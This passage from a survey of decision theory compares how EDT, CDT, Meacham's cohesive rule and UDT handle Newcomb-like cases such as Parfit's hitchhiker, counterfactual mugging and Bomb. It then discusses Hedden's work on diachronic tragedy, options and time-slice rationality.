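MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sort decision theories in much the same way. They draw a causal diagram of each problem, with one node for the agent's decision and another for the rule that produces it. To act as she would have committed herself to act, an agent has to choose the rule instead of the decision and set aside what she has observed. Choosing a rule while still taking the observations into account hardly ever changes the verdict, so a difference in standpoint includes both steps.

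### Newcomb's problem, early and late

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which one-boxing is hard to accept. The predictor is the agent's long-dead great-grandfather, who was right only 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic for her eighteenth birthday. Under EDT, taking one box is still worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and taking both is worth 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000. The evidential version of Meacham's rule gives the same figures if people's strategies match the predictions as often as their acts do. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, regardless of when the prediction was made.

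The causal version of Meacham's rule is the only one of the five theories for which the prediction's date matters in itself. Its verdict also depends on what "following a strategy" means. Meacham evaluates a strategy by supposing that the agent will act in accordance with it. If this supposition concerns only her acts, the nearest world where she takes one box has the same past as the actual world, including the prediction, so she should take both boxes even if the prediction came late. The causal version favours one box only if it treats her strategy as a lasting trait that a predictor can detect.

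Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, builds this into a theory called policy-based causal decision theory. Its diagram of Newcomb's problem has a node for the agent's policy, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. An act's score is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(policy = a)) · U(o)

The sum runs over outcomes o, and "policy = a" means being the kind of agent who does a in this problem. As in the formula for functional decision theory, *do* means setting one node and changing only what depends on it. One-boxing scores higher because being a one-boxer causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. Barnett prefers this to an evidential choice of policy because of cases like the smoking gene, where being the kind of person who smokes may be evidence of having the gene but doesn't cause anyone to have it.

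The arrow from policy to prediction makes sense if the predictor examined the agent, because her trait already existed. If the prediction came before her birth, the predictor can only have examined things that later shaped the trait, such as her parents' genes. Changing the trait would then not change the prediction, so the causal version favours taking both boxes.

This also helps with Greene's worry that an ur-prior has no date, so that someone who reasons from it can't tell whether the prediction is still to come. The worry assumes that the agent adopts her strategy at the moment of the standpoint. But an ur-prior only measures how plausible things are without evidence, and nobody adopts anything from it at a particular time. The relevant date is when her trait arose. Her strategy can prescribe one box if she learns that the prediction came after that date and two if she learns that it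 came before. She needs a credence about the order only if her evidence leaves it open, and the threshold for taking one box is then about 0.1%, as before.

UDT's verdict depends on how the predictor worked. If the great-grandfather somehow computed what the agent's algorithm would return, she should take one box, but if he went by the family's character, she should take both. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the closely related functional theory favours two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because most predictors, like the one who goes by eye colour, wouldn't need to run the agent's algorithm. According to MacAskill, this undermines the theory's motivation, since the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, suggested that its defenders could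 accept two-boxing in such cases.

In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT disagree about which kind of dependence matters. When the prediction is late, CDT and the causal version of Meacham's rule disagree about the standpoint from which to evaluate the choice. When the prediction is early and the predictor ran the agent's algorithm, the causal version and UDT disagree about what the agent is.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

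In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is stranded in a desert without cash. A selfish driver, who is very good at predicting people, will take her to the city only if he expects her to withdraw $10,000 there and give it to him. Once she arrives, he can't make her pay. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time.

- A strategy of paying is worth 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $10,000) = $980,100.
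- A strategy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

Once the hitchhiker reaches the city, she is safe whether or not she pays, so paying only costs her $10,000. EDT and CDT therefore tell her to refuse, while the two versions of Meacham's rule and UDT tell her to pay. The two groups disagree only about the standpoint from which to evaluate her choice. The causal version of Meacham's rule agrees that she should pay because the driver judges her in the desert, where she already has the trait he is looking for.

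Gratitude or a sense of fairness may influence people's judgements here. Carlsmith suggests replacing the driver with a mean and unconscious machine that demands that the agent burn the money. He would still be happy to pay, and points out that in the desert the agent would gladly strap a bomb to her arm that would go off if she didn't pay. Paying without the bomb would be simpler. The case is easier for policy-based theories than the transparent-boxes case because it has no counterpart to the empty box. If the driver misjudges an agent who would have paid, the agent stays in the desert and has no choice to make.

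An agent may also have failed to carry out an earlier step of a plan. In an example Barnett developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She gets a $100 discount if she registered last year, but she can't remember whether she did. If her credence that she registered is *p*, the expected value of joining is $50*p* − $50(1 − *p*) = $100*p* − $50, so under EDT and CDT she should join only if *p* is at least 1/2. The best complete strategy is to register and then join. Meacham's formula evaluates that strategy as if she follows it throughout, so it favours joining even if she is 90% sure that she forgot to register and expects to lose $40. Barnett avoids this by comparing policies that differ only in the present choice.

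### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In Carlsmith's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent is a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. It and a perfect copy sit in separate rooms and receive identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 ("cooperate") or take $1,000 for itself ("defect").

Let *p* be the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate. Under CDT, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so the agent defects. The two programs are certain to do the same thing, so under EDT cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, and the agent cooperates. The evidential version of Meacham's rule also recommends cooperating. So does UDT, because both programs run the same algorithm, and its output determines what happens in both rooms. Carlsmith thinks this case refutes CDT, which compares the options using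 outcomes that the agent knows can't occur, such as cooperating alone.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent who follows a causal theory defects here even if she chooses a whole policy without regard to observations. In their version, both agents come from the same source code. On the physical view of an agent, changing her policy means changing what her own copy of the code produced, which doesn't affect her twin's policy. The twin's policy would change only if the code's output changed everywhere, which is what changing a policy means on the logical view.

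But this verdict depends on where the two programs came from. Suppose a machine copied the original on Monday and both programs choose on Friday. If the agent is the original, its strategy on Monday caused the copy to have the same strategy, so cooperating is $999,000 better than defecting. If it is the copy, its strategy has no influence on the original, and cooperating is $1,000 worse. An agent who can't tell which it is and gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 should cooperate even under the causal version, for an expected gain of $499,000. UDT and the causal version therefore disagree only if the agent knows it is the copy, or if both programs come from a common source.

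On the logical view, it is also hard to say when two things run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it wherever an ordinary one prints it. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign convention reverses the sign's meaning, and different functions if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which function the foreign one computes. This matters little for a perfect copy in an identical room, but it matters for a predictor who models the agent only roughly. The problem doesn't arise for EDT, which requires only a correlation. With these payoffs, EDT favours cooperating whenever the chance that the two choices match exceeds 50.05%.

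### A letter about termites

EDT and the evidential version of Meacham's rule use the same kind of dependence, so their verdicts can differ only because of the standpoint each takes. They do differ in a case that Carlsmith takes from Yudkowsky and Soares. Termites would cost a homeowner $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether she has them, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter.

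Once she has the letter, paying means that she has no termites, so EDT tells her to pay. CDT tells her not to, because paying can't remove termites. Now suppose that 1% of houses have termites, whatever strategy their owners follow.

- If she would pay, she gets the letter whenever she has no termites. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.
- If she would refuse, she gets it only when she has termites. Her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

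Paying changes how often she receives bad letters but not how often she has termites, so both versions of Meacham's rule and UDT recommend refusing. Carlsmith regards this case as a better counterexample to EDT than the smoking gene, because the smoker may notice her urge to smoke. If the gene works through that urge, smoking then gives her no further evidence about whether she has the gene.

A small change to the letter reverses the policy-based verdict. Suppose the predictor writes to everyone once a year, however they respond, and puts termites only in the houses of people who would refuse. A strategy of paying then costs $1,000 a year, and a strategy of refusing costs $1,000,000. Under CDT, the homeowner should still refuse, but under the other four theories she should pay.

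### Counterfactual mugging

Omega, an honest and highly accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if she would have paid $100 on tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for the $100. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and she will never meet Omega again.

Before the toss, a strategy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. After tails, paying is worth −$100, so EDT and CDT recommend refusing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT might recommend paying if the game recurred, but Nesov rules out repetition. McClennen's resolute chooser also refuses, because she never had a chance to adopt a plan.

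She should pay under UDT, and also under both versions of Meacham's rule given certain assumptions. The evidential version requires that her initial credences give both outcomes of the toss some probability and that, on those credences, her strategy is evidence of Omega's prediction. If her initial credence in heads is *h*, paying is better when $10,000*h* exceeds $100(1 − *h*), that is, when *h* is above 1/101. The causal version also requires that her strategy influence the prediction, which is possible if Omega studies her during her life. If she was born after the toss and her first credences already included the result, Meacham's rule supports refusing when "initial" is read literally, but still supports paying when it refers to an ur-prior.

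Counterfactual mugging isolates the standpoint more cleanly than the transparent boxes do. Most people who take only the left-hand box can see a million dollars when they choose, whereas everyone who pays Omega loses $100, and the people who receive $10,000 never have to choose. One commenter compares paying Omega to reimbursing a friend who bought the agent a losing ticket, one of the last two $100 tickets in a draw for $10,000. Another replies that the friendship gives the agent a reason to pay that she doesn't have with Omega.

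A similar problem can arise without a supernatural predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of their environment, describes a card game in which Alice may show her card. She would like to show a low card, but if she always does so, hiding a card reveals that it is high. To keep a high card secret, she has to hide low cards too, which leaves her worse off when she holds one. UDT allows her to do this, though *Embedded Agency* adds that the theory makes sense only if her earlier self could foresee every situation.

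This is a demanding condition for someone who has never heard of Omega. Another commenter under Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once she meets Omega, but an updateless agent still has to ask which of them her prior made more likely. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) accepts that updatelessness is right for someone who only wants to maximize expected value by a given prior. But Soto thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because a bad prior could keep guiding their actions.

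Carlsmith replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $1,000. If it is even, Omega pays $1,000,000 to people who would have paid had it been odd. The agent learns that the digit is odd. There may never have been a time when anyone knew about the game but not the digit, so it is unclear which earlier standpoint she should use.

UDT and Meacham's rule can give different verdicts here, because only UDT's prior can be uncertain about mathematics. Dai's "mathematical intuition" may give each parity a probability of 1/2, in which case a strategy of paying has an expected value of $499,500. Meacham represents beliefs as probabilities over possibilities, and on the usual understanding pi has the same digits in every possibility. Even an ur-prior then assigns probability 1 to the digit being odd. A strategy of paying therefore has an expected value of −$1,000,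 and she should refuse under both versions of the rule.

### Bomb

MacAskill devised the case that critics of policy-based theories cite most often. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note saying she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

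Under EDT and CDT, she should pay the $100. Judged in advance, though, the strategy of taking Left carries only a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, while taking Right always costs $100. Left is the better strategy if she values her life at less than $10²⁶. If she values it at $10 billion, for example, the expected cost of Left is $10⁻¹⁴. Under UDT and the evidential version of Meacham's rule, she should therefore take the bomb. Under the causal version of the rule, she should do so only if the predictor examined her during her life.

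MacAskill argues that this verdict violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who knows what each act will bring should take the best one. The same principle already counted against leaving $1,000 beside an empty box. He adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would do as well, in case nobody should be completely certain of anything. With the transparent boxes, the agent's strategy at least usually earns a million dollars, whereas here she dies for the sake of a strategy that would have saved her $100. If we judge decision rules by how intuitive their verdicts are, as Meacham proposes, this verdict counts heavily against his own rule.

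One reply is that the case leaves out what the simulation sees. A commenter under MacAskill's essay points out that if the simulation sees no bomb, the agent can follow the strategy "Left if it is safe, Right if there is a bomb". The simulation then takes Left, so she almost always finds Left safe, and in the rare case of an error she pays $100 and lives. UDT and the evidential version of Meacham's rule both recommend this strategy. The objection still holds if the simulation sees a bomb, because the same strategy would then lead the predictor to put a bomb in Left almost every time.

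*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) offers another reply, that the agent can't know whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is sure to take Left, she should be nearly certain that she is the simulation, since real people like her hardly ever see a bomb. But this assumes that the simulation has experiences like hers and cares what happens to the real person. Carlsmith raises the point about caring against a similar attempt to make CDT favour one box in Newcomb's problem. A simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing from the prediction, so CDT still favours two boxes. The reply also doesn't help the evidential version of Meacham's rule, which recommends Left if the predictor used an equally reliable method other than simulation.

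Demski defends the verdict directly. Because the case includes a predictor who is almost always right, it describes other ways things could have gone, and Demski thinks we may judge strategies by those chances. He also thinks every decision problem should come with a definite account of how agents come to face it. A critic can easily supply one by supposing that a trillion trillion people who would all take Left face the predictor, so that about one of them finds a bomb. Demski can say that their strategy serves them well as a group, but the critic is asking what the unlucky one should do. Judging her act by the chances she started with assumes the standpoint in dispute.

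Carlsmith's reply challenges one-boxers who reject policy-based theories because of Bomb. The friend who knows what is in the opaque box, and therefore always advises taking both, is applying Guaranteed Payoffs. In the attic version, an agent who takes one box downstairs and opens it can still go back up for the $1,000. If she refuses, she violates the principle, and if she would go back, her great-grandfather may have foreseen it. Someone who follows EDT can consistently one-box and avoid the bomb, but she has to give weight to her uncertainty about the box's contents, which she would stop doing as soon as she looked.

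### The verdicts side by side

In the table, an "early" prediction comes before the agent's birth, and a "late" one comes from a predictor who examined her during her life. Predictions are late unless marked otherwise.

| Case | EDT | CDT | Evidential cohesive | Causal cohesive | UDT | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, late | One box | Two | One | One | One, if the predictor ran her algorithm | Dependence; standpoint |
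| Newcomb, early | One box | Two | One | Two | One, if the predictor ran her algorithm | Dependence; view of the agent |
| Transparent boxes, stingy predictor | Both | Both | Left only | Left only | Left only | Standpoint |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay | Standpoint |
| Forgotten gym registration | Join if *p* ≥ 1/2 | Join if *p* ≥ 1/2 | Join | Join | Join | Standpoint |
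| Dilemma against a copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect if both come from shared code; cooperate if it may be the original | Cooperate | Dependence; view of the agent |
| Termite letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Dependence (EDT and CDT); standpoint (EDT and evidential cohesive) |
| Counterfactual mugging, coin | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay | Standpoint |
| Counterfactual mugging, digit of pi | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay, if its prior is unsure of the digit | Standpoint |
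| Bomb, if the simulation sees it | Right | Right | Left | Left if late, Right if early | Left | Standpoint; view of the agent if early |
| Smoking gene | Don't smoke, unless she notices the urge | Smoke | Don't smoke, if the gene affects strategies | Smoke | Smoke | Dependence |
| Yankees and Red Sox | Red Sox | Yankees, if she ignores her own likely choice | Yankees | Yankees | Yankees | Dependence; standpoint |
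| Death in Damascus | Either city | Unstable | Either city | Either city | Either city | Dependence; standpoint |
| Satan's Apple | Every piece | Every piece | May stop | May stop | Stops, if a near-best policy is enough | Standpoint |

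## 2012–2015: Hedden on foreseeable losses over time

Eve takes every piece of Satan's apple, although throughout she would rather take none than all. Philosophers have described many other people who foreseeably harm themselves in this way, and have often concluded that these people's preferences must be irrational. In his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Brian Hedden (2012) collected such cases and argued that this conclusion doesn't follow.

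### Tragic sequences

A *tragic sequence* is a series of acts that an agent at all times ranks below some other series she could have performed. Her preferences are tragic if they lead her to prefer each act in such a series when the time comes to choose it. Hedden calls the resulting foreseeable loss *diachronic tragedy*. In the published article, *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2015), he says he prefers this name to "money pump" and "diachronic Dutch book" because the agent need not lose money or make bets.

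One of Hedden's examples adapts a story by Derek Parfit. A Russian nobleman, aged 20 and fervently left-wing, will inherit $100,000 when he is 60. He knows that by middle age he will be just as fervently right-wing. He can now sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes, whether or not he signed. If he makes both donations, their effects cancel out.

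| What he does | His ranking at 20 | His ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the left only | 1st | 4th |
| Gives to neither side | 2nd | 2nd |
| Gives to both sides | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gives to the right only | 4th | 1st |

At 20, he does better by signing, regardless of what he will do later. If he won't give to the right, signing gets him his first choice instead of his second. If he will, it gets him his third choice instead of his fourth. At 60, he does better by giving to the right, for the same reason. He therefore gives away the whole inheritance and achieves nothing, though at both ages he would rather keep the money. His younger and older selves are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma.

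The nobleman's preferences change, but a tragedy can also happen to someone whose preferences stay the same. Suppose a woman prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. She has one pie of each kind and will receive three offers:

1. A blueberry pie in exchange for a cherry pie and 10 cents.
2. An apple pie in exchange for a blueberry pie and 10 cents.
3. A cherry pie in exchange for an apple pie and 10 cents.

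She likes each exchange, so she accepts. After the first she has one apple pie and two blueberry, and after the second she has two apple and one blueberry. The third leaves her with the pies she started with and 30 cents less. In the traditional version of this money pump, she starts with a single pie and each offer depends on her having accepted the one before, so she can avoid the loss by refusing the first offer. Hedden uses a version by Tom Dougherty in which she receives all three offers whatever she does.

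Tragic preferences need not be as odd as hers. Someone may have no preference between a scuba trip and a safari, even if one of them comes with an extra $50. She sees two boxes, one with a scuba ticket and one with a safari ticket, and must add $50 to one before choosing which to take. Her preferences allow her to put the money with the scuba ticket and then take the safari ticket, though she would always have preferred the safari with $50 to the safari alone.

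Dougherty showed that people who care only about pain still to come can get into similar trouble if they also dislike risk. A coin toss has determined a patient's surgery. If it landed heads, she has four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. If it landed tails, she has three on Thursday. By Wednesday she will have forgotten whether she had surgery on Tuesday. She can take one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, which change the length of Thursday's surgery:

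| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's pill | 29 minutes shorter | 31 minutes longer |
| Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes longer | 30 minutes shorter |
| Both pills | 1 minute longer | 1 minute longer |

On Monday, heads would mean more pain ahead than tails, so the first pill narrows the difference between the two outcomes but adds a minute of pain on average. By Wednesday, tails would mean more pain ahead, so the second pill narrows the difference without adding any pain on average. She takes both pills and is certain to suffer for an extra minute.

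Hedden adds Eve's preference for dominant options to the list, along with people who don't conditionalize and people who don't defer to the credences they expect to have later. He also includes people whose preference between two prizes can reverse when the prizes are placed in otherwise identical lotteries, as it does for the agent in McClennen's tree. He assumes throughout that the agent either can't bind herself or doesn't know that she can.

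### The No Way Out Argument

Hedden doubts that a foreseeable loss is enough to show that someone's preferences are irrational. An inflated opinion of their own talents tends to make people happier and more successful, but this doesn't make an accurate opinion irrational. Philosophers also apply the inference selectively, since they use it against people with circular preferences but are reluctant to use it against Eve. Hedden therefore looks for the best argument behind it, which he calls the No Way Out Argument:

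1. Preferences are irrational if there are cases in which, whatever someone does, she does something that, given those preferences, she rationally ought not to do.
2. Anyone with tragic preferences faces such cases.
3. Therefore, tragic preferences are irrational.

The nobleman seems to illustrate step 2. He ought to sign at 20, he ought to give to the right at 60, and he ought not to do both. He can't meet all three requirements. But the third applies "ought" to a sequence of acts, and Hedden holds that "ought" applies only to an agent's options, which at any time are the decisions she can make then. The nobleman can *decide* at 20 on a sequence of donations, and this decision may be rational or irrational. The sequence itself, which takes 40 years, is not a decision and so is not one of his options.

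Whether the nobleman made a mistake depends on what he believed when he made each decision. Suppose he correctly believes at 20 that he can settle now what he will do at 60. If he signs and leaves the later donation open, he decides irrationally, because he could have decided to sign and never give to the right. Now suppose that belief is wrong. He decides at 20 to give only to the left, but reconsiders at 60 and gives to the right. Each decision was the best he could make given his beliefs and preferences at the time. The same is true if he believes at 20 that he has no control over his later self, signs, and later gives to the right. He can therefore lose the whole inheritance without making an irrational decision, so step 2 is false.

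This doesn't make every tragic preference rational. Hedden sketches a separate argument against circular preferences, inspired by Niko Kolodny. Preferring one thing to another is justified only if there is more reason to want the first. If there is more reason to want apple pie than blueberry, and more reason to want blueberry than cherry, there can't also be more reason to want cherry than apple. At least one of the woman's preferences is therefore unjustified, whether or not anyone offers her a trade. Hedden doubts that a similar argument exists against Eve's preferences, which he regards as perfectly defensible.

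### Why only decisions count as options

Hedden is concerned with what people ought to do in light of their beliefs. Someone who justifiably believes that some pills are painkillers ought, in this sense, to give them to a friend with a headache, even if they are really rat poison. Hedden thinks this "ought" should guide people, give grounds for criticizing them, and help to predict what they will do if they are rational. From these roles he derives three conditions on an agent's options: she must be able to take each of them, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

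His example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She could in fact get across, but she seriously doubts it, and it would be strange to call her irrational for turning back. If crossing were one of her options, its expected utility would average over only the outcomes in which she reaches the other side, so it would ignore the danger of being swept away. The expected utility of *deciding* to cross includes that danger, because she can decide to cross and still fail.

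Suppose Jane has a twin with the same beliefs and desires who isn't strong enough to cross. If physical acts were options, Jane and her twin would have different options, though neither could tell which of them she was. Hedden argues that they can make the same decisions, because what someone can decide depends only on her mind. On Bratman's view, for example, people can decide to do anything unless they believe they wouldn't carry out the decision.

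Hedden supports his account with the case of Professor Procrastinate, which he adapts from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor is invited to write an article for a prestigious volume. It would be best to accept and write the article, and worst to accept and not write it. He is able to write it but believes that if he accepts, he will put it off and never finish. He apparently ought to accept and write, since that is the best he can do. But he apparently also ought to decline, given what he expects of himself.

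On Hedden's account, accepting and then writing is not an option, so the conflict disappears. The professor can decide to accept or decide to decline, and he expects that deciding to accept would end badly. On Bratman's view, he can't decide to accept and write, because he believes he wouldn't carry out the decision. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people can make decisions they believe they won't carry out, as when a prisoner decides not to betray his comrades though he knows he will crack under torture. But even if the professor can decide to accept and write, he expects that he still wouldn't write the article, so he ought to decide to decline.

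This may seem too lenient towards people who expect little of themselves. Hedden replies that we can criticize the professor for something other than his decision. He may be weak-willed now, or his belief that he is weak-willed may be poorly supported or result from past weakness. If his evidence is good but misleading, and he didn't get it through his own irrationality, Hedden thinks he deserves no criticism at all.

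Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, takes a stricter view of a similar case. In his example, a professor could easily review a student's paper but knows that he would watch an old James Bond film instead. Fullhart agrees that the professor ought to decline, but thinks the student could still blame him for not reviewing the paper, since only the professor's own unwillingness prevents it.

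### Objections to this account of options

Hedden's third condition requires that people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. But suppose a demon, of a kind Harry Frankfurt imagined, will strike someone down if she is about to make a certain decision. She can't make that decision, though nothing in her mind reveals this. Hedden replied in the thesis that the rational "ought" doesn't apply to people in such a demon's power.

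Koon (2020) tests this reply in *Options Must Be External* with a man whose guardian angel would stop him only from deciding to jump into a woodchipper. The angel never has to intervene, and the man wastes his savings on lottery tickets when he could have invested them. He is surely still open to criticism. Hedden's 2015 book limits the exemption to people who can't make the decision that looks best to them. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who prevents the man only from investing. The man would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.

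Koon's more general objection doesn't involve demons. For anyone at any moment, there could be a person in the same mental state who will be killed by a bus before she can decide anything. That person has no options. If people in the same mental state must have the same options, then nobody ever has any. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the outside world and needn't be decisions. On Koon's account, an option is a complete combination of the smallest bodily and mental movements under the agent's control.

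Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks that Hedden is on the right track but that decisions raise the same difficulties as physical acts. A skilled marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different positions, and he controls which one. "Deciding to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish among them, but he wouldn't recognize his decision if we described it by exact angles. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to make a particular decision. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, revises the account so that options are usually decisions the agent is certain she can make.

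These objections barely weaken Hedden's reply to the No Way Out Argument. The reply requires only that a sequence of acts is not an option for someone who can't now settle how it will go. Koon's options also begin with what the agent can do immediately, but they can extend far into the future if the agent is resolute enough and her surroundings are stable enough. By that standard, a sufficiently resolute nobleman has the option at 20 of giving only to the left. Hedden reaches a similar verdict when the nobleman correctly believes that his decision will last.

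Fullhart shows that one can reject the argument without taking a position on whether options are decisions. He finds Hedden's account contentious because people ordinarily think of physical acts as options. If sequences can be options too, he would reject step 1, because what someone ought to do depends on which alternatives we compare. The nobleman ought to sign if the alternative is not signing, and ought to give nothing if the alternative is giving to both sides. These judgements concern different sets of alternatives, so they don't contradict each other.

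But he can't act on both. Fullhart thinks only the judgement about the single act should guide him, since it takes account of what he knows about his other choices. In one of Fullhart's examples, a teenager will get a car if she completes 1,000 chores over the summer. She would prefer doing the chores and getting the car to doing no chores and getting no car, but she knows she is very likely to give up partway. Fullhart thinks she should not start, and should go out on the lake with her friends instead.

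### Eve's choices and Meacham's rule

Hedden's argument supports the 2004 verdict that Eve can be rational and still lose her place in the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues denied that there are separate norms for whole sequences of choices, and Hedden's account of options would explain why there are none. When Satan offers the pieces one at a time, taking all of them is not itself a decision, so it cannot be an irrational one. If she believes that no decision to stop would last, she decides rationally each time she takes a piece.

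On his account, she would be at fault if she believed that such a decision *would* last and didn't make one. But if she makes one and later reconsiders, the 2004 reasoning applies again and she ought to take the next piece, just as the nobleman ought to give to the right once he has reconsidered at 60.

The argument is less relevant to the transparent boxes. An agent who sees the million and takes both boxes makes only one choice, and when she makes it she prefers no other available act. Her act is therefore not a tragic sequence by Hedden's definition, even though she would earlier have preferred a plan to take only the left-hand box.

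Meacham's rule doesn't depend on the step Hedden rejects, since it prescribes only single acts. We could restate it in Hedden's terms by letting a strategy assign a decision, instead of an act, to each decision problem. Hedden's account of options determines which decisions the agent should compare, but not how she should rank them. When he calls each of Eve's decisions rational, he ranks decisions by their expected utility at the time, which is the method Meacham disputes. A defender of standard decision theory can use Hedden's account to explain why Eve's loss doesn't prove that she made a mistake, but needs a different argument for ranking decisions this way.

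Hedden's reasons for his account count against some versions of Meacham's rule. He thinks that what people ought to do depends only on their present mental states, an idea he develops further in *Time-slice rationality*. If "initial credences" means the first credences someone ever had, two people who now agree about everything might have to act differently because they started life with different opinions. Meacham's second formula and an ur-prior that is the same for everyone both avoid this problem.

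Professor Procrastinate is a problem for all these versions. Under Meacham's rule, he should accept the invitation, just as the alcoholic should go to the bar, because the rule scores each strategy on the supposition that the agent follows it. Hedden avoids a similar problem in Jane's case by evaluating her decision to cross, but this doesn't help the professor. Supposing that he follows the strategy of accepting and writing includes supposing that he will decide to write when the time comes, and he doubts that he will.

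## 2015–2026: whether rationality concerns only the agent at a moment

Hedden's verdict on the nobleman relies on the idea that what people ought to do depends only on their present state of mind. In 2015 he defended this idea in an article about belief and, more fully, in a book that also covers preferences and action. If it is right, nobody is required to do something *because* she once planned it or had certain credences. The idea therefore threatens resolute choice and at least some versions of Meacham's rule.

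### Hedden's two claims

Hedden's article begins with Frank, a physicist who accepts one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, though he learns nothing new. Physicists at a conference in Frankfurt disagree with one another just as widely. Frank seems irrational and they don't, which suggests that people must agree with themselves over time in a way that they needn't agree with others. Hedden thinks the only relevant difference is that the physicists have different evidence. His view, time-slice rationality, consists of two claims:

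- **Synchronicity:** what attitudes a person ought to have at a time does not directly depend on her attitudes at other times.
- **Impartiality:** in determining what attitudes she ought to have, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

The past can still matter indirectly, for example through the memories it leaves.

His first argument uses puzzles about personal identity. A machine in New York scans a woman called Pre, destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as either of them. Lefty then learns something new. We seem to need only her evidence, not a theory of survival, to work out what she should believe. But conditionalization ties a person's credences to her *own* earlier ones, so Pre's credences constrain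 Lefty if she is Pre, whereas she may start from any permissible prior if she is a new person.

One could replace identity with psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with Pre. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how a rule like conditionalization could take those degrees into account. He also asks why continuity with some past person should affect what the evidence supports.

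His second argument appeals to a moderate internalism, on which being rational means believing and behaving sensibly given one's perspective, which is one's present mental state. He illustrates it with a case from Arntzenius. A fair coin determines whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians replace her memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. Suppose she goes by the mountains. She is certain of her route on the way, but once she arrives she would have the same memories either way, so her credence that she came by the mountains should apparently fall to 1/2. Conditionalization requires her to stay certain, because she has learned nothing that bears on the question. Meacham used the same case in 2010 to show that conditionalization conflicts with internalism, though he did not reject conditionalization. Weatherson (2015),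 in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant to argue for the opposite conclusion, that facts a person has retained from the past can be part of her evidence even if nothing about her present state reveals them.

### Bets between earlier and later selves

The best-known defence of conditionalization is that people who violate it will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In Hedden's example, someone's credence in E is 0.5 and her credence in H given E is 0.75, but if she learned E, her credence in H would be only 0.65.

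| | E and H | E and not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, offered now | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2, offered now | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3, offered only if she learns E | −$35 | +$65 | Not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks exactly fair to her when the bookie offers it, so she accepts the first two for a cent and the third for another cent.

When E is true, her earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, as the nobleman's were. Nobody infers from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma that one of the prisoners is irrational. The argument for conditionalization assumes that a dilemma between one person's selves does show irrationality, and Hedden rejects that assumption. The same reply could also be made to McClennen, who considers it an advantage of resolute agents that they can carry out plans other people have to give up.

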